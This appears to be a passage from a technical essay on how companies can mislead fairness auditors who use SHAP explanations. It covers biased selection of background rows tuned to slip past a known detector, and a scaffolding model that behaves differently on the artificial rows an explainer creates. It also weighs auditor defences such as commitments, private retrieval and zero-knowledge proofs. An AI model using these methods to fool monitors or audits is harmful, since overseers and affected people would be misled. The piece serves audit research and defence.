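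$$\beta\sum_{j}\omega_j c_j+\lambda\,W(B,B_\omega)$$

The number β is 1 if the honest global value is positive and −1 if it is negative, so that making the first term smaller pushes the value towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance, computed on model outputs:

$$W(B,B_\omega)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\big|f(z_i)-f(z_j)\big|$$

π_ij is the amount of probability that moves from row i to row j. Each row starts with 1/N, and row j must end up with ω_j. The positive number λ sets the balance between the two aims. A large λ keeps the outputs close to the original distribution but leaves the SHAP value nearly unchanged, while a small λ allows a large reduction that the auditor is more likely to notice.

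The SHAP attack differs from the method of Fukuchi and colleagues in two ways. They fix the number of cases in each bin and minimise the distance subject to that, whereas the SHAP attack trades the distance off against a second term. They also measure distance between the rows' features, because their detector has the features but not the lender's decisions for its reference data. The SHAP attack measures distance between outputs, because the auditor has outputs for the whole group and no other columns. It does not restrict how far the distributions of age, income or any other column may drift.

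To see why the company can solve the problem efficiently, substitute the distance into the objective. Every bit of probability that moves from row i to row j then costs

$$\beta c_j+\lambda\,\big|f(z_i)-f(z_j)\big|$$

and the company wants the cheapest complete set of moves. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard kind of problem that asks for the cheapest way to send a fixed quantity through a network. The network has a source, a node for each row as a candidate for the sample, a second node for each row as a member of the original group, and a sink. Sending a unit from the source to candidate j costs βc_j. Sending it on to original member i costs λ times the difference between the two outputs. Every original member passes exactly one unit to the sink. The flow that enters candidate j, divided by N, is the weight ω_j. Known algorithms solve this in a time that grows roughly as N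 to the power 2.5.

As stated, the problem has an even simpler solution, which the paper doesn't mention. Because nothing limits how much weight a candidate may receive, each original row can pass its whole share to the candidate that adds least to the objective, regardless of where the other rows send theirs. Suppose one row has a coefficient of −0.4 and an output of 0.6, and another has a coefficient of −0.1 and an output of 0.7. Replacing the first row with the second reduces the first term of the objective by 0.3 and changes the output by 0.1, so it lowers the objective whenever λ is below 3. In the running example, the outputs are all equal, so replacing (1,0) with (1,1) lowers the objective at any λ. Several rows may have the same stand-in, and the company draws its sample with replacement, so the same person can appear in it more than once.

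To choose λ, the company first draws the explained rows honestly at random and computes the coefficients. It then tries a range of λ values from large to small. For each one, it computes the weights, draws 100 samples and runs the auditor's test on all of them. Among the λ values for which the test detects manipulation in fewer than 10% of samples, the company keeps the one that gives s the smallest global value in absolute terms, and it draws the final sample with those weights. This assumes that the company knows which test the auditor will use. If some coefficients are positive and others negative, a very small λ could push a negative global value past zero and make it large and positive, but the company would reject that setting because it compares absolute values.

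### How far reweighting can go

Two limits on the attack follow from the definitions, although Laberge and colleagues don't state either of them.

The global value of s is a weighted average of the coefficients c_j, so it must stay between the smallest and the largest of them, whichever background rows the company chooses. In the running example the coefficients are −0.4 and −0.2, so the company can bring the value no closer to zero than −0.20, and no selection of real rows will make the sensitive feature look irrelevant. Someone who wanted to discredit the model could move the value the other way, but no further than −0.40. The company knows this range before it decides whether to cheat. The auditor can compute coefficients only for the supplied rows, which may be the ones the company selected for their small coefficients.

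The range of possible global values is wider if the company also selects the explained rows. The only limits are then the smallest and largest local values across all pairs of explained and background rows. Laberge and colleagues list this as future work in their conference slides. The problem is harder because the weights of the explained rows multiply those of the background rows, so the objective is no longer linear.

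The range shrinks to a single point if the model is additive. In this audit, every explained row has s = 0 and every background row has s = 1. If g_s is the separate contribution of s to the output, then for every pair of rows

$$\phi_s(f,x,z)=g_s(0)-g_s(1)$$

All the coefficients are equal, so reweighting them changes nothing. Like the genetic algorithm, this attack therefore needs an interaction that involves the sensitive feature.

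Whether a model is additive depends on the output scale. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose that switching s from 1 to 0 lowers the log-odds by 1. A predicted probability of 0.5 then falls to 0.27, a loss of 0.23, while one of 0.9 falls to 0.77, a loss of 0.13. Background rows can therefore have different coefficients on the probability scale, and the company can exploit those differences. Using the log-odds scale removes them, but the SHAP values then no longer sum to the demographic parity difference.

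Interactions between features also cause feature explanations to disagree with one another. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad prove that explanation methods that score groups of features disagree because of interactions between the groups, and they reduce the disagreement by choosing groups that limit these interactions. Grouping would defeat the attack in the running example. If s and u count as one player, that player gets −0.4 against every background row, so the choice of rows can't change its score. But the auditor would then be unable to tell how much of the −0.4 belongs to s, which is what the audit was meant to find out.

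### What happens to the bar chart

Laberge and colleagues attack the signed global value, but many reports show mean absolute SHAP, which drops the sign of each explained row's local value before averaging. Mean absolute SHAP is never smaller than the magnitude of the signed global value, and the two are equal when no local values have opposite signs. So if the sensitive feature lowers the score of every explained row, both before and after the attack, mean absolute SHAP falls by exactly as much as the signed value shrinks in magnitude. The running example meets this condition because it has only one kind of explained row, and its mean absolute SHAP in the audit falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

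When local SHAP values for s have different signs across the explained rows, they can cancel, which lets the company shrink the signed mean. For example, suppose two explained rows have local values of −0.3 and −0.1, averaged over the background. The signed mean is −0.2 and mean absolute SHAP is 0.2. If reweighting the background changes the local values to −0.15 and +0.15, the signed mean becomes zero, but mean absolute SHAP only falls to 0.15. An auditor who asks for both figures would see the difference.

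An ordinary bar chart usually explains a mixed population against a background from the same population. The earlier example of such a population had half its rows at (0,0), a quarter at (1,0) and a quarter at (1,1). Suppose the company shifts the rows with s = 1 to the same 20:80 mix as before and leaves the (0,0) rows at one half. The bars then depend on whether the altered rows serve only as background or also as the rows to explain:

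| Rows used | Bar for s | Bar for u |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rows throughout | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Altered background, honest explained rows | 0.135 | 0.065 |
| Altered rows in both places | 0.120 | 0.080 |

The reweighting that lowered the signed value by 20% in the audit lowers the bar by only 10% when the explained rows are unaltered, because the rows with s = 1 get their credit from comparison with (0,0) rows, whose weight has not changed. If the altered table supplies both the background and the explained rows, the bar falls by the full 20%.

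A mixed background also removes the protection that additive models have in the two-group audit, because the company can now change the balance of the groups. Suppose 70% of the population are men and being a man adds an amount a to every score. If the background matches the population, the bar for sex is 0.42a. If the background is all male, men's local values are zero and women's are −a, so the bar drops to 0.30a. Anyone who looked at the sex column would spot an all-male background, but a smaller shift in the balance would be harder to see.

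A company could also attack the bar directly by minimising mean absolute SHAP plus the same distance penalty. This is still a linear program that standard software can solve, although it is no longer a plain flow problem. The published experiments measured only the signed value, so it is unclear how well this attack would work on real models.

### The hiring example

Laberge and colleagues first tested their attack on the simulated hiring data, in which the employer considers only height and muscle mass. The simulation has 6,000 applicants, half of them women. Men average 177 cm and women 163 cm, with figures based on a study of 468 adults. Muscle mass depends on sex and height, and two other columns contain random noise. Sex doesn't affect the employer's decision once height and muscle mass are known, so any weight on the sex column comes from the model rather than the historical decisions.

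The company supplied 100 rows from each group. Selective sampling reduced the size of the SHAP value for sex much more than the genetic algorithm or a brute-force search did, and the auditor's test did not detect the selective sampling.

A brute-force attacker draws many fair random samples and keeps the one with the smallest value for the sensitive feature. The advantage is that every draw really is random, but large deviations are extremely rare. In the running example, moving s from −0.30 to −0.24 with 100 background rows requires at least 80 rows of the kind (1,1). A fair draw produces such a sample about once in 1.8 billion attempts, whereas reweighting makes it typical.

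### Results on four real data sets

The main experiments used four data sets that are common in fairness research. The researchers trained random forests and XGBoost models on five random splits of each. They also trained neural networks on all four data sets, but attacked them only on COMPAS and Adult, because the other two have too many features for the exact explainer and the tree explainer doesn't work on neural networks. This leaves ten combinations of data set and model type, or 50 possible attacks across the five splits. The paper reports 46 of them. The company supplied 200 rows per group in every case.

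| Data set | Records | Prediction | Sensitive feature | Gap in average output | Median reduction in the feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 offenders | Reoffending within two years | Race (African-American or Caucasian) | 0.11–0.12 | About 90% |
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above 50,000 dollars | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | About 50% |
| Marketing | 41,175 bank customers | Subscribing to a term deposit | Age (30 to 60, or not) | 0.10–0.11 | About 90% |
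| Communities | 1,994 communities | Violent crime below the median rate | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | 0.50–0.54 | About 50% |

The researchers solved the flow problem on all the background rows at once for COMPAS and Communities. Adult and Marketing were too large for this, so they used five random subsets of 2,000 rows and averaged the weights, a shortcut that Fukuchi and colleagues had also used.

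The reductions varied between attacks. On both Adult and Communities, the most successful attack removed about 90% of the sensitive feature's value, far more than the median, and Laberge and colleagues conclude that luck plays a part. In one Adult example, gender went from having the most negative value of any feature to sixth place. A reader of that chart would probably look first at the features above gender, and might accept several of them as legitimate reasons for a difference in predicted income.

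The attack keeps the distribution of outputs nearly constant, so the sum of all the SHAP values hardly changes. The other features together must therefore gain roughly what the sensitive feature loses. The explanation still accounts for the whole disparity but misstates how much each feature contributes to it.

Because of the range limit, a global value can shrink by 90% only if at least one background row has a coefficient that is at most a tenth the size of the honest value or has the opposite sign. So in the typical COMPAS or Marketing model, the sensitive feature received almost no credit, or credit in the opposite direction, when measured against some real people in the background group. Those models must contain strong interactions involving the sensitive feature.

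However, the percentages are relative, and the largest come from the two data sets with the smallest gaps in output. Removing 90% of a small attribution may shift less than removing half of a large one, and the paper does not summarise the absolute amounts. For an auditor who compares the sensitive feature's attribution with a fixed threshold, the amount left matters more than the percentage removed.

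Brute force, like the genetic algorithm, achieved smaller reductions than selective sampling on every data set. The comparison with brute force seems fair in that the random search ran for as long as the attack took to find its weights. A company could run the random search for days, but the odds in the running example suggest that it would gain little.

### Several sensitive features at once

An auditor of a model trained on the Adult dataset has reason to look beyond gender, because the relationship and marital status columns overlap with it, most obviously when a record lists someone as a wife. If the company shrinks the SHAP value for gender and the attribution shifts to relationship, the auditor may object just as strongly.

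Laberge and colleagues therefore tried to reduce all three values together. They replaced each row's single coefficient with a sum over the three features, using the sign of each feature's honest value, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The total is still linear in the weights, so the company can still find them by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. Because the method aims only to reduce the total, one value can grow if the others shrink by more.

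In preliminary runs on three random forests and three XGBoost models, all three features had large negative SHAP values before the attack. The attack moved two of them much closer to zero, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor who examined all three would still have seen one large negative value.

This kind of audit should be harder to fool. In the running example, if both s and u are sensitive, each background row has a combined coefficient of −0.4, so no reweighting can reduce the total. In general, the SHAP values of all the features sum to the difference in average outputs, which the company must preserve to avoid detection. The more features the auditor treats as sensitive, the closer their total comes to this fixed sum. The argument is exact only when the auditor treats every feature as sensitive, because otherwise the company can still shift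 credit to the remaining features.

### Where the attack does not apply, and later work

Laberge and colleagues state two main limitations. The attack manipulates only one sensitive feature, except in preliminary runs, and it applies only to interventional SHAP. They chose this version because most explainers in the SHAP library use it.

The published attack is limited to interventional SHAP because it requires the global value to be a weighted sum of fixed coefficients. Observational SHAP does not have this form. When income is present, for example, it averages over people with similar incomes and divides by their total weight, so changing the weight of one row alters how much the others count. A company could still try to bias the sample, but it would need a different method to find the weights, so this limitation does not show that observational SHAP is safe.

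The restriction on fairness measures is looser. The same decomposition works for any measure that is a difference between two groups' average outputs, including those that compare only people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity, for instance, compares the average outputs of people in each group who repaid their loans, so the company would reweight rows within that smaller population. The researchers left experiments on such measures to future work.

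Later papers have studied parts of the scenario, but so far only the inventors of the SHAP attack seem to have measured the attack itself. Lafargue and colleagues reran the older method and measured a fairness ratio, so their results concern how easily a biased sample escapes notice and provide little evidence about SHAP values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) uses a similar scenario with a vendor and an auditor, but the vendor changes how the features are encoded.

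Other work treats the choice of background rows as a source of instability even when no one is trying to mislead. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different background samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. On the web page *Research Interests*, Laberge calls this variation "sub-sampling disagreement", recommends that analysts routinely compute it, and cites the attack as proof that it matters.

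Measuring that variation helps only if the analyst can draw fresh rows from the full data. Suppose the auditor in the running example receives 100 background rows, 80 of them (1,1), and estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling them. The standard error is 0.008, which gives a 95% interval for s from about −0.26 to −0.22. This narrow interval excludes the honest value of −0.30 because every resample is drawn from the rows the company selected.

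## Testing the rows supplied and drawing them independently

Resampling the supplied rows cannot expose a biased selection, but the auditor can compare the model's outputs on those rows with its outputs for everyone in both groups, which the company disclosed before choosing the rows. If the rows are a fair random sample, their outputs should look like a random draw from the full list. Laberge and colleagues provide a detector that tests this.

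### The detector

The detector runs two tests on each group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of outputs. The auditor draws M outputs at random from the disclosed list, runs the model on the M supplied rows, and finds the threshold t at which the two sets differ most:

$$KS=\max_t\big|\hat F_{\text{drawn}}(t)-\hat F_{\text{supplied}}(t)\big|$$

Here F̂(t) is the share of a set's outputs that are no greater than t. The Wald test compares averages. If the full list has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the auditor computes

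$$\text{Wald}=\frac{\text{mean output on the supplied rows}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

For a fair sample of reasonable size, this number approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

The detector runs two tests on each of two groups, which gives four chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, it applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the four tests. Each test rejects at the 1.25% level, and the auditor suspects manipulation if any of them rejects.

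At that level, the Wald test rejects when its statistic is beyond about 2.5 in either direction. This happens when the average output is off by about 0.18 standard deviations with 200 rows, or about 0.06 with 2,000. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.25, these are shifts of 0.044 and 0.014 in the average predicted probability. With 200 rows, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at a gap of about 0.16, for example if half of the drawn outputs but two thirds of the supplied ones are below 0.4.

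Anyone using the detector should change two details. The algorithm as printed runs the Wald test on the auditor's own random draw, so it doesn't check the company's rows. The appendix has the correct version. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the supplied outputs with a fresh draw of only M outputs, although the auditor holds the full list. Using the whole list would require no further data and, if the list is much longer than the sample, would lower the rejection threshold at 200 rows from about 0.16 to 0.11.

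Laberge and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate by running the detector 1,000 times on truly random samples. It raised an alarm in 3.8% to 5.0% of runs, depending on the data set and model. Four independent tests would give 4.9%, but lower rates are unsurprising because the two tests on each group use the same outputs and often reject together.

### Why the selected rows passed

Laberge and colleagues report that the auditor consistently failed to detect the selected rows. This is largely because the company keeps only weightings that the same detector catches in fewer than 10% of its trial samples. The more informative result is that, even with this restriction, the company achieved median reductions of 50% to 90% in the sensitive feature's SHAP value.

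The attack's penalty also limits the shift in averages that the Wald test is meant to detect. The penalty keeps the Wasserstein distance between the distributions small, and the difference between their averages cannot exceed that distance. Other tests on the same outputs would probably do little better with 200 rows.

More rows would help the auditor. If a weighting shifts the average output by 0.06 standard deviations, the Wald test would reject about 5% of samples of 200 rows but 57% of samples of 2,000. The company would notice this in its trial runs and choose a milder weighting, so the auditor would get a less distorted explanation even if the test detected no manipulation.

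But no number of rows helps if the outputs don't change. In the running example, every background row has an output of 0.6, so neither test detects the company's shift in the mix from 50:50 to 20:80, even with 200,000 rows.

### Testing the columns

The selection is obvious to an auditor who knows how the ordinary feature u is distributed in the full group. Half of the group has u = 1, but 80% of the supplied rows do. With 200 rows, a test on this share gives

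$$z=\frac{0.8-0.5}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}}\approx 8.5$$

which is far beyond any usual threshold. The auditor needs only one extra number from the company, the share of the group with u = 1.

In this example, each background row's coefficient is −0.4 + 0.2u, so the average coefficient, which is the global value of the sensitive feature s, depends only on the share of rows with u = 1. With 200 rows and a test at the 1.25% level, the company could raise that share from 50% to at most about 59% without detection, which would move the global value from −0.30 to −0.28 rather than −0.24.

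The same holds for any model in which the sensitive feature interacts with the other features one at a time. Its coefficients are then sums of separate contributions from each background column, so anyone who reproduces every column's distribution also reproduces the global value. Distortion is still possible if the sensitive feature interacts with two or more others jointly, as when sex matters only for young applicants with low incomes. The company could then favour particular combinations of age and income while leaving both columns' distributions unchanged. It could build this requirement into the attack, since keeping a column's average fixed is a linear constraint on the weights.

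Testing many columns also makes each test weaker. With 100 columns and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test must use the 0.05% level, so a column split 50/50 would have to shift to about 62/38 in 200 rows before its test rejected. The company normally supplies the column distributions too. These are useful if the company has to disclose them before it knows which feature the auditor will examine, or if the auditor can compare them with outside figures such as a census.

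Repeated rows are another possible sign. The published attack draws rows with replacement, so heavily weighted rows recur. A fair sample of 200 draws from 10,000 rows should contain about two matching pairs. If the company spreads the weight evenly over only 1,000 of those rows, the sample should contain about 20. The detector doesn't count repeats. A careful company could avoid them by drawing without replacement, so their absence is only weak evidence of fair sampling.

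Lafargue and colleagues give the best available evidence on what a broader set of tests can achieve, although they study a fairness ratio rather than SHAP values. In their scenario, a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, holds the full data and checks the sample that a company gave its auditor. For most of the tests, the authority draws many random samples from the full data and measures each one's distance from the full data. It rejects the company's sample if that sample is further away than 95% of the random ones. The seven tests use several measures of distance, and some compare all the features as well as the outcomes.

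Lafargue and colleagues then looked for the highest fairness ratio that a manipulated sample could have while passing all seven tests. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They tried several ways of building the sample, some of which alter records instead of selecting them.

| Data set | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
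| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Doubling the sample reduced the room for manipulation on every data set but didn't eliminate it. On the income data, a sample of 4,000 rows could still raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.84, past the regulatory threshold of 0.8. The fraud data allowed the largest changes because only about 1% of cases are positive, so replacing a few records changes the ratio greatly. SHAP values may behave differently because they depend on averages over all pairs of rows, but there is little reason to expect that passing a set of tests would guarantee that an explanation hasn't been manipulated.

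### Telling manipulation from sampling noise

Even an honest company's sample gives SHAP values with some error, and an auditor has to know how large that error is likely to be before accusing anyone. In the running example with 200 background rows, the earlier sampling formula gives a standard error of about 0.007 for the signed global value s. About 95% of honest samples would give an s between −0.314 and −0.286, so the −0.24 from the selected rows cannot plausibly be due to chance.

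The interval that Laberge and colleagues print is half as wide as it should be. It would contain the true value about 67% of the time instead of 95%, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly suspect about a third of honest samples.

To use the correct interval, the auditor still needs an estimate that doesn't come from the company's selection. In the example, a second, independently drawn sample of 200 rows would be enough. The two estimates would differ by about 0.06, more than six times the difference's standard error of 0.009, which would show that at least one sample was not a fair draw from the group.

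On real data, the noise can be large enough to matter. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements. They drew 100 different random backgrounds of each size and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each. Going from 100 to 1,000 background rows reduced the variance of the local SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the measurement, with a median of 13. This is roughly the tenfold reduction expected from averaging ten times as many independent rows.

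Yuan and colleagues also compared the rankings that an importance bar chart would show. They divided each ranking into quarters and measured how closely two rankings agreed on the features in each quarter. Average agreement was 0.87 with 100 background rows and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 is perfect agreement. The exact order was much less stable. Their score for neighbouring pairs, borrowed from machine translation, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. Features at the top and bottom of the ranking moved less than those in the middle.

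If a sensitive feature moves a place or two in the middle of the chart, an auditor therefore has weak evidence of manipulation, but a fall from the top deserves an explanation. The study covers one data set and one network, so its numbers are not general thresholds.

Mean absolute SHAP is harder to judge because random errors of opposite sign cancel in a signed average but not in an average of absolute values. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), there was no method for computing a confidence interval for this measure, despite its popularity. The paper develops estimators with a known approximate distribution, which analysts can use to build such intervals. Until such methods are in common use, an auditor who sees only a bar chart can hardly tell whether a change in a bar exceeds the noise.

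The explainer can also add noise. Kernel SHAP, the library's regression-based approximation, evaluates only some of the possible sets of present features and chooses them partly at random. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) explained each of ten rows 20 times and found that repeated runs on one row could select different features. An auditor should therefore fix the explainer and its settings before comparing two samples, and use an exact or tree-based explainer where possible.

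Choosing a background that represents the data better than a random sample would can reduce noise without using more rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) describes random subsampling as a common and often overlooked source of error, and proposes using a compressed version of the data instead. A simpler option is to summarise the background with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its average. The SHAP library suggests this when it warns users that large backgrounds are slow.

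Either method can be useful to an honest analyst, but an auditor should be wary of accepting such a summary from the company. A summary is not a random sample, so the detector's 5% false-alarm rate no longer applies. The averages that k-means produces may also be off-distribution and match no real person. An auditor who wants a summary would do better to make it from data that the company did not select.

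### Letting the auditor draw the rows

The company's freedom to select rows comes from the agreement that it will do the sampling. Lafargue and colleagues recommend against this arrangement, and advise auditors to secure the right to see the full data or to request further samples. Several kinds of access would restrict the company, and they differ in what they disclose:

| What the auditor gets | What this makes difficult | What the company can still do | What it discloses |
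|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's outputs, and rows chosen by the company | Supplying rows with unusual outputs | Select rows whose outputs are typical | Each person's output and sensitive feature, and full rows for the sample |
| The same, plus the distribution of each column | Shifting the mix in any one column | Select unusual combinations of ordinary values | Summary statistics as well, which may expose people in very small categories |
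| Rows at positions that the auditor picks from the list of outputs | Selecting rows | Substitute a different row with the same output | The same as the top line |
| Rows picked in this way from a table the company has committed to | Selecting or substituting rows | Falsify the table before committing to it | The same as the top line |
| The full table | Selecting or substituting rows | Falsify or omit records beforehand | Every record |
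| Cryptographic proof that the explanation is correct | Misreporting scores or switching models | Choose the rows, unless the proof covers that choice | Possibly only the explanation and what the company must make public about the model |

In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, letting the auditor choose the rows would not reduce privacy any further, because the company would still hand over the same number of full rows. If each entry in the list of outputs has a number, the auditor can pick 200 numbers at random and ask for those rows. The company may worry that the auditor will choose rows that make the model look bad, but a public random draw would address that concern.

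The auditor should then run the model on each row and compare the result with the listed output. This check makes it hard to pass off one person's row as another's when the model's outputs are finely graded. It offers no protection in the running example, where the company could answer a request for a (1,0) row with a (1,1) row, because both have an output of 0.6. Tree-based models can also give different people identical outputs, because all rows that reach the same leaf in each tree get the same prediction.

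A cryptographic commitment closes this gap. For each row, the company computes a short code from the row and a secret random number, then publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the row, but the company cannot later find a different row that produces the same code. Once the auditor has announced the random positions, the company reveals only those rows and their secret numbers, and the auditor recomputes the codes to check that they match.

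Commitment prevents the company from changing the table later, but it doesn't ensure that the data are true. A company that expects the audit could change u from 0 to 1 in some of the records before it publishes the codes. To move s from −0.30 to −0.24, it would have to falsify 30% of the background rows. If the auditor could check ten randomly chosen people against outside records, the auditor would find at least one falsified row about 97% of the time. Even an auditor with access to the full table, who can rule out selection from the table, still depends on what the company put in it.

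Outside knowledge can also help less directly. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor uses data similar to the company's to decide which models would be plausible. A cheating company wants to return answers that look fair while staying within that plausible set. Because it doesn't know the set, the best it can do is change as few of its honest answers as possible, and the auditor detects the manipulation if the result is implausible. This protection depends on secrecy, because a company that knew exactly what the auditor considered plausible could choose answers to fit, much as the SHAP attacker tunes its weights on a known detector.

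### When the company answers the queries

Independent rows are of limited use if the company deploys a different model from the one the auditor queried. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could change its decisions after an audit while keeping every answer it gave the auditor. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each and the audited model approves half of each, so there is no disparity. To create the greatest possible disparity, the company would approve the 500 refused members of one group and refuse the 500 approved members of the other. An auditor who checked 400 people could prevent at most 400 of these 1,000 changes, and the other 600 would produce a disparity of 0.6.

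Even this assumes that the auditor checks only people whose decisions the company wants to reverse. A random check of 400 people would include about 200 such people, leaving a disparity of 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the model can give any answer for any person. Verma and colleagues achieved smaller changes than the theoretical figure when they used logistic regression and neural networks. More checks reduced the scope for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

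A company can also falsify its answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that this takes few false answers. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two yes-or-no predictions hides a disparity of 0.01.

Their remedy is to hide which rows the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate rows. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the owner learning which one. Because the company can't tell which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. The auditor also includes a few rows whose true answers it already knows, for example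 from using the company's public service, and a false answer on any of these exposes the company.

Godinot and colleagues report that a retrieval query to a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds and 855 kilobytes of traffic. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

The gain in detection is probably smaller than they suggest. With 2,000 candidates, equal groups and a hidden sample of 400, a company that wanted to hide an excess disparity of 0.10 would need to change 20 answers (5%) if it knew the sample. Their theorem gives 310 changes among the 2,000 candidates (15.5%) for a 95% chance of passing. With five known answers, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the probability of detection would rise from 18% to 48%. But the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. If approval rates are near 50%, a standard normal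 approximation suggests that about 174 changes are enough, which would make the probability of detection about 30%.

The protocol also doesn't transfer easily to SHAP, which needs the model's output on hybrid rows as well as real ones. If the auditor sends these hybrids as ordinary queries, the company can see which rows they come from. The company can't practically prepare all the answers in advance either, because 2,000 candidates in each group and 12 features give about 16 billion possible combinations. The auditor and the company could agree on a much smaller random selection of hybrids, but this would increase sampling error.

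### Proving that an explanation is correct

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LIME, which approximates a model near one row with a simple linear model. The company commits to its model's weights, and the model's general structure is public. Each time a customer submits a row, the company returns a prediction, an explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model. This prevents the company from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, and from replacing the model after the audit, as long as someone keeps checking the proofs.

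Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the calculation itself, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating all of LIME inside the proof. The company finds the best linear model in the usual way and proves only that it is the best, which takes less work. On a server with 64 processors, the slowest proof for a neural network with standard LIME took 1.5 minutes to produce. The proof was 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds.

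Those figures are for explaining single rows. A global SHAP explanation with 200 explained rows and 200 background rows covers 40,000 pairs. With 12 features, an exact calculation involves up to 164 million hybrid rows. Following one random switching order for each pair would reduce this to about half a million, which might still take a lot of computation to prove. For tree-based models, a proof could perhaps follow the faster exact algorithm.

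In the attack of Laberge and colleagues, SHAP runs correctly on the selected rows. To stop the attack, a proof that SHAP ran correctly would also have to show that the rows were drawn fairly from a committed table.

ExpProof already contains a step that could serve this purpose. LIME needs random points around the row it explains, and a company that chose those points itself could steer the explanation. So the company commits to a random number, the customer then sends another, and the sum of the two determines the points. Neither side can control the outcome. If SHAP's background rows were chosen the same way, the company could prove that it had followed the draw without showing the auditor any rows. But the auditor could then not look for impossible combinations of values or check people against outside records, and would have to trust that the committed table is true.

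Secure hardware can also run an agreed calculation on data the auditor never sees. Godinot and colleagues note that this requires trust in the manufacturer and is impractical in many regulatory settings.

### Real cases of interference

Research on manipulating SHAP uses public data sets and simulated companies, and documents no case of a company doing this in a real audit. Companies have reportedly interfered with outside scrutiny in other ways, however. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better than it was. As in the SHAP attack, the company improved what the regulator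 would see without fixing the underlying problem, which shows why hiding the questions from the company could matter in practice.

Godinot and colleagues also mention cases where errors in data that companies shared with researchers undermined published work, and a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Both problems could arise without bad intent, but they left outsiders drawing conclusions from material they could not verify. Lafargue and colleagues point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected test conditions and temporarily reduced their emissions.

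The lack of a known SHAP case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an auditor who receives only 200 rows and a list of outputs may have no way to discover a biased selection later.

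## Models that behave differently on the rows SHAP creates

An auditor who draws every row at random from honest data can still get a false explanation, because interventional SHAP also runs the model on rows it creates. Suppose the explained row is a man who is 180 cm tall, weighs 81 kg and has a BMI of 25.0, and the background row is a woman who is 160 cm tall, weighs 60 kg and has a BMI of 23.4. SHAP can combine her height with his weight and BMI, but a person of that height and weight would have a BMI of 31.6, so the new row can't describe a real person. If two rows differ in all 12 columns of a table, SHAP can combine them in 4,096 ways, and only two of the results are the original rows.

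Much of what SHAP measures can therefore come from rows on which the model will never have to make a decision. A company can change the model's outputs on those rows without affecting a single customer. (Attacks that rearrange the scores after prediction, as in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024), work differently.)

### The scaffolding attack

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a model out of two others. Their target was any explainer that queries a model on altered rows, which includes both SHAP and LIME. The combined model is

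$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here f is the biased model that the company wants to use for decisions on bail or credit, and ψ is a harmless model that ignores the sensitive feature. A classifier chooses between them. To train it against SHAP, the company does the following:

1. It takes its own real rows and labels them as real.
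2. It copies each row, replaces a random subset of the values with background values, and labels the copy as artificial unless it happens to match a real row.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier, in their case a random forest with 100 trees, to tell the two groups apart.

The company doesn't need to know whom the auditor will pick. It only needs a rough idea of how the explainer creates its rows.

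A short calculation shows why this hides the sensitive feature. Suppose the classifier never errs, the two rows of a pair differ in every column, and the harmless model uses a single column, the foil. On each walk from the background row to the explained row, the first and last outputs come from the biased model and all the others from the harmless one. A feature other than the foil can change the output only where the walk crosses from one model to the other, which requires it to be switched first or last. Each of these happens in one ordering out of d, so the feature's local value is

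$$\phi_i=\frac{\Delta f-\Delta\psi}{d}$$

where Δf and Δψ are the differences between the two rows in the biased and the harmless output. The foil gets this amount plus Δψ. The sensitive feature gets exactly as much as any irrelevant column, even though it alone determines the real decisions.

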